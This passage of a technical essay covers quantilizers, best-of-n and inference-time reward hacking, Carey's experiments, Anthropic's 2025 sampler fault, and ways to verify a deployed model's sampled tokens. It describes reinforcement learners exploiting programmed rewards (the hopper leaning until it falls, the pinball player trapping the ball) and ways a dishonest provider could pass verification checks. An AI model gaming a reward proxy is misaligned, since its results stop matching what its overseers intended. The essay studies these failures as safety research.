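The last column shows why distance from the exact quantilizer is the wrong property to verify. The best of ten draws falls outside the true top tenth with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so its additive error is large. It still satisfies the same cost bound as the exact quantilizer, because it never gives an action more than ten times its base probability.

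Sriraman and Block remark that the additive error of their method is at most 1/N. This is not always true. When N = M = 10, the method is best-of-ten and the error is 0.35 rather than 0.1. Their main theorem is unaffected because it depends only on the average rank, which falls short of the exact quantilizer's by at most 1/N.

### Reward hacking

Research on language models reached the same mathematics through a practical problem with best-of-n. As n grows, the predicted reward of the chosen answers keeps rising, but beyond some threshold their true reward may fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines this pattern as reward hacking. Huang and colleagues proved that it can happen when n is large, and they observed it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose with n and then fell.

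Sriraman and Block measure quality by win rate, the probability that an answer is truly better than a fresh draw from the base model, with ties counting as half. Suppose the reward model wrongly ranks a fraction ε of random pairs of base-model answers. Best-of-n gives no answer more than n times its base probability, so the reward model wrongly ranks the chosen answer against a fresh draw with probability at most nε. This is the quantilizer's cost bound, with an answer's cost defined as the probability that the reward model wrongly ranks it against a fresh draw.

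If ε is 0.01, the limit for best-of-1,000 is 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. For a random choice from the top 100 of 1,000, the limit is 0.1, and it is still 0.1 for a random choice from the top 100,000 of a million. Keeping the factor at 10 as the number of draws grows therefore removes the danger of drawing too many. Sriraman and Block derive the method from an optimization problem that rewards high scores and penalizes giving an answer more than M times its base probability. The solution is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, which draws from the top 1/M of the base distribution. They prove that well-tuned best-of-n is also optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, and they expect it to remain the usual choice where a designer can tune n.

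Huang and colleagues instead propose an algorithm that penalizes the average squared ratio between the new and base probabilities. It has optimal guarantees for expected true reward when the reward model's average squared error is small, but Sriraman and Block show that it can be arbitrarily worse than their own algorithm for win rate. Limiting the average squared ratio protects much less against rare disasters than limiting the ratio for each action. If the squared ratio averages at most 10 under the base distribution, a disaster with base probability one in a million can still reach a probability of about 0.003, compared with 0.00001 if the ratio itself is at most 10 for every action.

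Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study when quality actually falls. Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers whose score is above a share u of base draws. Best-of-n then has the expected true reward

∫₀¹ r(u)·n·u^(n−1) du.

With n = 64, almost half of the weight lies above u = 0.99, so a reward model's errors in the top 1% matter greatly, although they barely affect its average accuracy. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can get worse as n grows only if r(u) decreases over some range of u.

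Whether average quality falls as the number of draws grows depends on the reward model's rare large errors. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise and true rewards are bounded, normally distributed noise never causes a decline, and with Laplace noise quality levels off. With much heavier-tailed noise, an extremely high score is eventually more likely to come from a huge error than from a good answer, and average quality returns to that of a random draw. In simulations with up to 512 draws, Gui and colleagues found clear declines in 24 of 54 settings, including every setting with the four heaviest-tailed types of noise. Quality can fall below that of a random draw if the noise is largest for bad answers.

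Declines were less common with real reward models. In the clearest mathematics case, the reward model was given only the answers, and accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at n = 256. When the same model was also given the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 64 with no statistically clear decline. In a separate public collection with 32 answers per question, declines were rare and all occurred in code generation.

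These results concern ordinary mistakes, which are often too common for the cost bound to be useful. If 40% of base answers are wrong, the bound for best-of-four is 160%. The bound is useful for harms that are very rare under the base distribution, but a test with a few hundred answers per question would probably never include one. Gui and colleagues make a similar point with a theorem about hidden tails. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and two reward functions differ only for the top share δ of answers, best-of-n has nearly the same value under both until n approaches 1/δ. Therefore, no finite collection of answers can show that a much larger n would be safe.

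### Where the base distribution comes from

The limit on expected harm is relative to the base distribution, so it gives no protection if that distribution is itself dangerous. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. Agents that settle for good enough results might build a maximizer to do the work, a known weakness that this weighting would also help against. If people would delegate to a maximizer once in 10,000 decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000.

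In practice, the program would draw from a learned model of human behavior, which can be wrong. If the model rates a dangerous action as 100 times more probable than it is among people, a 0.1-quantilizer can take that action 1,000 times as often as people do. An exact sampler doesn't help, because the error is in the specification.

A uniform distribution over possible plans does not have to be learned, but it loses the connection with safe behavior. It also gives a dangerous plan more weight the more ways there are to write it down. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* analyzes the tendency to seek power in decision rules that include best-of-k and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution.

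The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects more broadly that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the generative model it draws from to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it needs a lot of computation for a modest gain. The first objection is right about the worst case, because making an action 1/q times as likely can also multiply the expected harm by 1/q. But in the four-plan example, expected harm rises from 1 to 10 under quantilization and to 1,000,000 under maximization, so a quantilizer compares much better with a maximizer than with the generative model. On computation, Sriraman and Block prove that any method that can only draw and score answers needs roughly M draws to compete with every policy that raises base probabilities by at most a factor of M. Best-of-n is already close to this minimum.

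### When imitation or maximization is better

The cost bound assumes that the utility function leaves out only harms, but it may also leave out benefits. Carey's analysis adds a hidden reward, positive or negative, to the utility of each action, and assumes that the average hidden reward under the base distribution is at least −k. Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on how large the hidden rewards can be.

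| Hidden rewards | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Never above 0, with no limit on losses | A quantilizer, with expected utility minus k/q |
| At most c, with no limit on losses | A quantilizer, with a further loss of (1/q − 1)·c |
| Losses of at most c, with no limit on gains | Maximization or imitation, whichever guarantees more |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation only |

Large hidden gains are a problem because they can mask large hidden losses. Suppose that two actions each have base probability 1/2, and that their hidden rewards are plus and minus a million, respectively. Imitating the base distribution gives an average hidden reward of 0, which looks harmless. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 that ranks the second action higher always chooses it, so it loses a million every time with no gain to offset the loss.

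If losses are limited to c, a maximizer guarantees the highest available utility minus c. Imitation guarantees the base distribution's expected utility minus k. Carey proves that no strategy guarantees more than the larger of these two values.

The limit on hidden gains is hard to justify for an agent whose actions have many side effects. MIRI mentions a related weakness, that ordinary quantilizers do badly when normal actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The guarantee is more plausible for narrow tasks where people already do almost everything right and the main concern is a rare disaster. For such tasks, a verifier can check the action probabilities but must assume the sign of the hidden reward.

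### Carey's experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the programmed reward differs from the true one. Each quantilizer was a neural network that learned to imitate the demonstrations with the highest programmed reward. Carey reports results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, each with five random seeds, and compares them with plain imitation and with a reinforcement learner that maximizes the programmed reward.

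| Task | Human demonstrations | Programmed reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Time needed to reach the goal |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Distance and time without falling |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

All three reinforcement learners exploited the programmed reward. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers had higher true scores than the reinforcement learners on every task.

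The quantilizers did less well against imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on all three tasks, which is more favorable than these results.

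The theory doesn't explain the pattern. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball has hidden rewards never above 0, so the quantilizer's guarantee applies only there, yet Hopper had the best result. Small samples may be part of the reason. The top 1% contains about 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Carey names two sources of error that the theorems don't cover: the program has only samples from the base distribution, and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer.

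The Hopper program also departs from the definition. The people who controlled the hopper could push each joint forwards, push it backwards or leave it alone. During the tests, the program used the average of the predicted moves at each joint instead of drawing one of these three. The average is usually a fraction that no person could have chosen, so the resulting action has base probability 0, and the cost bound wouldn't apply even if the network's predictions were perfect. The experiments are evidence about imitating the better demonstrations, and only indirectly about quantilizers.

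### Repeated choices

An agent that quantilizes each decision separately can lose most of its protection over time. Suppose a disaster happens only if the agent takes a risky option six times in a row, and the option has a base probability of 0.1 each time. An agent that follows the base distribution causes the disaster in one run in a million. If the risky option has the highest utility, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it at every step, so the disaster is certain. Each step multiplies the probability of disaster by 10, so six steps multiply it by a million.

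The factors do not multiply if each decision's cost depends only on the action at that step and the base distribution does not depend on earlier actions. The expected cost of each step is then at most ten times its base value, and so is the expected total. A verifier would have to use a model of the environment to establish this independence, since it can't be determined from the agent's code.

Another option is to apply the limit to whole plans. If a program draws 40 complete plans of 20 steps each from the base distribution and carries out the best one, the expected cost is at most 40 times the base value, however the steps interact. Choosing the better of two actions at each of the 20 steps also involves 40 candidates, but it can raise the expected cost to as much as 2²⁰, or about a million, times the base value. Choosing among whole plans also selects much less strongly, so the agent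 gives up some utility. It can't revise its plan unless the plans themselves describe how to respond to new observations.

Quantilal control finds a compromise for tasks with a finite number of states. Let z(s) be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends in state s, and let z₀(s) be the same share for a base policy. The unknown harm adds up over the states that the agent visits, and its average under the base policy is at most 1. Let η be the weight of harm relative to reward. A policy then guarantees a total of at least

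average reward − η·(largest value of z(s)/z₀(s)),

because the worst case puts all the harm in the state whose share has grown by the largest factor. The quantilal policy maximizes this expression. The limit concerns how often the agent is in each state, so it doesn't grow with the number of steps. If the discount is the same at every step, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state, and linear programming can find one in polynomial time.

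The states have to record whatever the harm depends on. In the example with six risky choices, they must include the number of consecutive risky choices so far. Otherwise the disaster doesn't belong to any state, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. The method also assumes that the designer knows how each action changes the state. A verifier therefore has to check the model of the environment as well as the sampler, because if the model is wrong, code that takes each action with the right probability still spends the wrong share of time in each state.

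## The token sampler of a deployed language model

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally draws each one at random. It is therefore a stochastic agent whose history is the text so far and whose action is the next token. When a model operates software or a robot, each command is a sequence of tokens drawn this way.

### From scores to a token

A neural network reads the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The sampler then

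1. divides each score by a number T, the temperature
2. raises e to the power of each result and divides by the total, a calculation called softmax, which gives probabilities that add up to 1
3. discards unlikely tokens
4. rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and draws one token.

The third step can use top-k, which keeps the k most probable tokens, or top-p, which keeps tokens in decreasing order of probability until their total probability reaches p. According to *COMS 4705*, a Columbia University course on language processing, top-p is by far the most popular method, and one reason to discard tokens is that very small probabilities are hard to estimate.

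If token i has score sᵢ, the specification is

P(i) = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σ e^(sⱼ/T)

for each token that the sampler keeps, where the sum runs over the kept tokens, and P(i) = 0 for all others. Here is an example with four tokens, T = 1 and p = 0.95:

| Token | Score | e^score | Softmax | After top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| advance | 4.09 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.606 |
| wait | 3.40 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.303 |
| reverse | 2.20 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.091 |
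| sing | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The first two tokens have a total probability of 0.90, so top-p also keeps "reverse" and then stops.

The specification has to state the order of the steps. With T = 0.5, the numbers in the third column become 3,600, 900, 81 and 1. The first two tokens then have 98% of the total, so top-p discards "reverse". If the code applied top-p before the temperature, "reverse" would stay, with a probability of 0.018. The additive error between the two versions is only 0.018, but the multiplicative error is infinite. The choice of rule also matters; Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), for example, propose one that recalculates the cutoff at every step from the whole distribution.

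Many systems draw a token by giving each kept token a random waiting time from an exponential distribution with rate e^(sᵢ/T) and choosing the one with the shortest wait. A token's chance of being chosen is its share of the total rate, which equals P(i). After taking logarithms, this is the same as choosing the token with the largest value of sᵢ + T·gᵢ, where gᵢ is random noise with a Gumbel distribution.

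Rounding can make this method select very unlikely tokens even less often than it should. A program can calculate a token's waiting time as −ln U divided by the token's probability, with U uniform between 0 and 1. If U is a 32-bit floating-point number below 1, −ln U is at least 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a token with probability 10⁻⁹ has a waiting time of at least 60. The selected token's waiting time averages about 1, so the program practically never selects the unlikely token. A top-p cutoff usually removes such tokens anyway.

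### The fault of August 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025. One was in the token sampler on servers that use Google's TPU chips.

A Claude model is spread over dozens of chips, so finding the most probable tokens means sorting numbers held in different places. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate top-k operation. *Faster Approx. Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast method of this kind from 2022, which splits the list into parts, takes the largest entry of each part and sorts only those. It loses the second most probable token if that token is in the same part as the most probable one. With 1,000 parts and a random arrangement, this happens about once in 1,000 times. A correct implementation never loses the most probable token.

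In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version of Anthropic's sampler occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, where the sampler should always choose it. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but XLA, the compiler that produces the TPU's instructions, could carry out some operations in 32 bits to save time. The most probable token could then differ between two operations.

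For example, suppose one operation computes the highest probability as 0.4010, and another keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that high. The nearest 16-bit value to 0.4010 is about 0.4004, so the top token fails the test and is dropped.

Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), it released a rewritten sampler that dealt with the precision problem, and it removed the workaround, which it thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the compiled top-k operation, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

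In the four-token example, suppose that top-k loses "advance" and the rest of the code works correctly on the other tokens. The sampler then returns "wait" with probability 0.77 and "reverse" with probability 0.23. The additive error is 0.606, the whole probability of the lost token. The error is worst when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token. If "advance" had a probability of 0.999, top-p would keep only that token, and a sampler that lost it could only return a token that the specification forbids.

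Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code there on September 4. User reports about Opus 3 matched this fault, and Anthropic withdrew the code there on September 12. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code as a precaution. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed community reports with helping to isolate the problems. The postmortem does not give the share of traffic affected by the sampling fault. Its figures of 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour, are for a separate fault that sent requests to the wrong servers.

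Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users reported. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores final answers can miss a bad token. For example, a fault that affected one token in 1,000 would affect 39% of 500-token answers, but many of those answers could still be correct. The three faults also overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The top-k fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

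Anthropic replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, moved some additional operations to 32-bit precision, and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It also worked with the XLA team on the compiler.

### Which proof would have caught it

A proof about the sampler's source code would have missed the top-k fault. The source code was correct, and Anthropic reports that its test program for the fault gives correct results on ordinary processors. The compiler introduced the error when translating the code to TPU instructions, and a source-level proof assumes that the compiler is correct, as Zar's proof does.

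The precision fault of 2024 is different, because XLA was working as intended. One of its settings allows it to use more precision than the program asks for. In pGCL, the precision of each operation can be modeled as a demonic choice. Someone who used this model and tried to prove that the top token always survives would have failed, and would have found the fault without studying the compiler's code.

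A verified compiler would have ruled out the top-k fault. The usual theorem, that compiled code gives the same results as the source, would be false for XLA with this setting because the extra precision changes the numbers, so the theorem would have to allow a set of results or a tolerance.

Checking each result is easier than verifying the compiler. A top-k result is correct if it contains k different tokens and no token outside it scores higher than any token inside it. Testing this takes one pass through the vocabulary. A proof can then treat the top-k operation as a demonic choice followed by a check, much as the cost bound for best-of-n holds for any reward model. The check also has to be compiled correctly, so it would be safer to run it on a different kind of processor, at least for a sample of requests.

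Ordinary tests might also have helped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests and noted that the published test for the compiler fault only prints its outputs. But a test of top-k alone could easily have passed, because the fault depended so much on the surrounding operations.

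### Recomputing the draw

A reference implementation can also check tokens after a service has sent them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this by fixing the random seed. The seed determines the noise gᵢ, so the token depends only on the scores. A verifier with the model's weights, the seed and the sampling rule runs the whole text through its own copy of the model in one pass. It then regenerates the noise and works out which token it would have drawn at each position.

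If the verifier's token t differs from the served token u, the method records the gap

(s_t + T·g_t) − (s_u + T·g_u).

A gap of 0.01 probably comes from rounding, but a gap of 3 is hard to explain that way. If the verifier's top-k or top-p step excludes the served token, the gap is treated as infinite and capped at a fixed maximum. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest servers produce.

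Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 2,000 prompts each. They introduced faults including a wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, model weights compressed to 4 bits, and 8-bit storage for the model's working memory of earlier text. The table shows the share of faulty samples that the check caught for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three to check. Each share is an average over false-alarm rates from 0 to 1%, converted from the published scores.

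| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | 59% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit working memory | 8% | 18% | 44% | 86% | 100% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The check missed the temperature change because the honest servers used different types of graphics processor, and the differences between them were larger than the effect of the fault. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the server, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this fault.

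Another experiment more closely resembles the fault at Anthropic. In 1% of draws, the sampler chose between the two most probable tokens with equal probability. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware, the average gap did not reveal this fault. A statistic that used only the largest gaps, roughly the top one in 10,000 on honest servers, perfectly separated faulty from honest samples at 10,000 tokens. A verifier therefore needs several statistics, because some detect small, frequent faults and others detect large, rare ones.

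Karvonen and colleagues cite Anthropic's incident as a motive for their work, but they attribute the Thai and Chinese characters that appeared in English answers to the dropped tokens. Anthropic traces those characters to a separate misconfiguration, which gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare.

Without a shared seed, a verifier can still measure the average probability of the served tokens. This test caught the temperature change, but detecting faults such as compressed weights takes about five to ten times as many tokens. A provider can also defeat the test. Compression lowers the average, and a slightly lower temperature brings it back to normal.

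### What numerical noise hides

Floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware, the software and the number of requests a server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers.

Noise can also push a token across the top-p cutoff. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier's rule excluded about 1 in 10,000 tokens from an honest server with matching hardware, 11 in 10,000 from one with an older processor, and 24 in 10,000 from one with different software. A single excluded token therefore doesn't prove a fault, even though the specification gives it zero probability.

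Suppose that an honest server returns 11 excluded tokens in 10,000 and a fault adds another 10. A verifier who only counts excluded tokens needs about 23,000 tokens to catch the fault 95% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate. If the fault adds only one excluded token in 100,000, the verifier needs about 170 million tokens, which is still affordable at a few dollars per million. The harder problem is that the verifier must know the honest rate to within 1%, while the rates for the three honest servers differ by a factor of up to 24.

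Removing the noise avoids this problem. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that fixes the seed and the order of operations, so a verifier can compare outputs bit by bit. Outputs from two machines with the same type of processor matched in all 10,000 test runs. If the runs were independent, the false-alarm rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Scores still differed by about 10⁻⁷ between two types of processor, so each type needs its own verifiers. But identical machines with the same compiler can also produce the same wrong token. A reference on different hardware is noisier, but it could reveal a compiler fault that the identical machines share.

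### Seeds and access

The verifier's random generator must stay synchronized with the server's. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), some programs skip the random draw when top-p leaves only one token. A verifier that makes the draw anyway uses the wrong noise for later tokens. As the table shows, the check would then flag an honest server within about 100 tokens.

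At temperature 0 there is no noise to match, so customers can already test services that run open models. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Two providers' results were consistent with the precision they advertised, and three differed more from the reference. Two of those three used an older conversation format, which probably explains much of the difference, so they were following a different specification and their samplers were not necessarily faulty. A dishonest provider could also pass the test by running the correct model only at temperature 0.

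Customers can't recompute Claude's tokens, because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights. Anthropic could run such checks itself or give an auditor access.

A provider that picks its own seeds can generate n answers from n seeds and send the one it prefers, and any of them would pass the check. This best-of-n selection can make an answer up to n times as likely as the specification allows. Letting the customer choose the seed prevents this, but a customer who also has the weights can then predict the output. If an agent's actions must stay unpredictable, the provider can instead commit to a secret seed in advance and reveal it only after the agent has acted.
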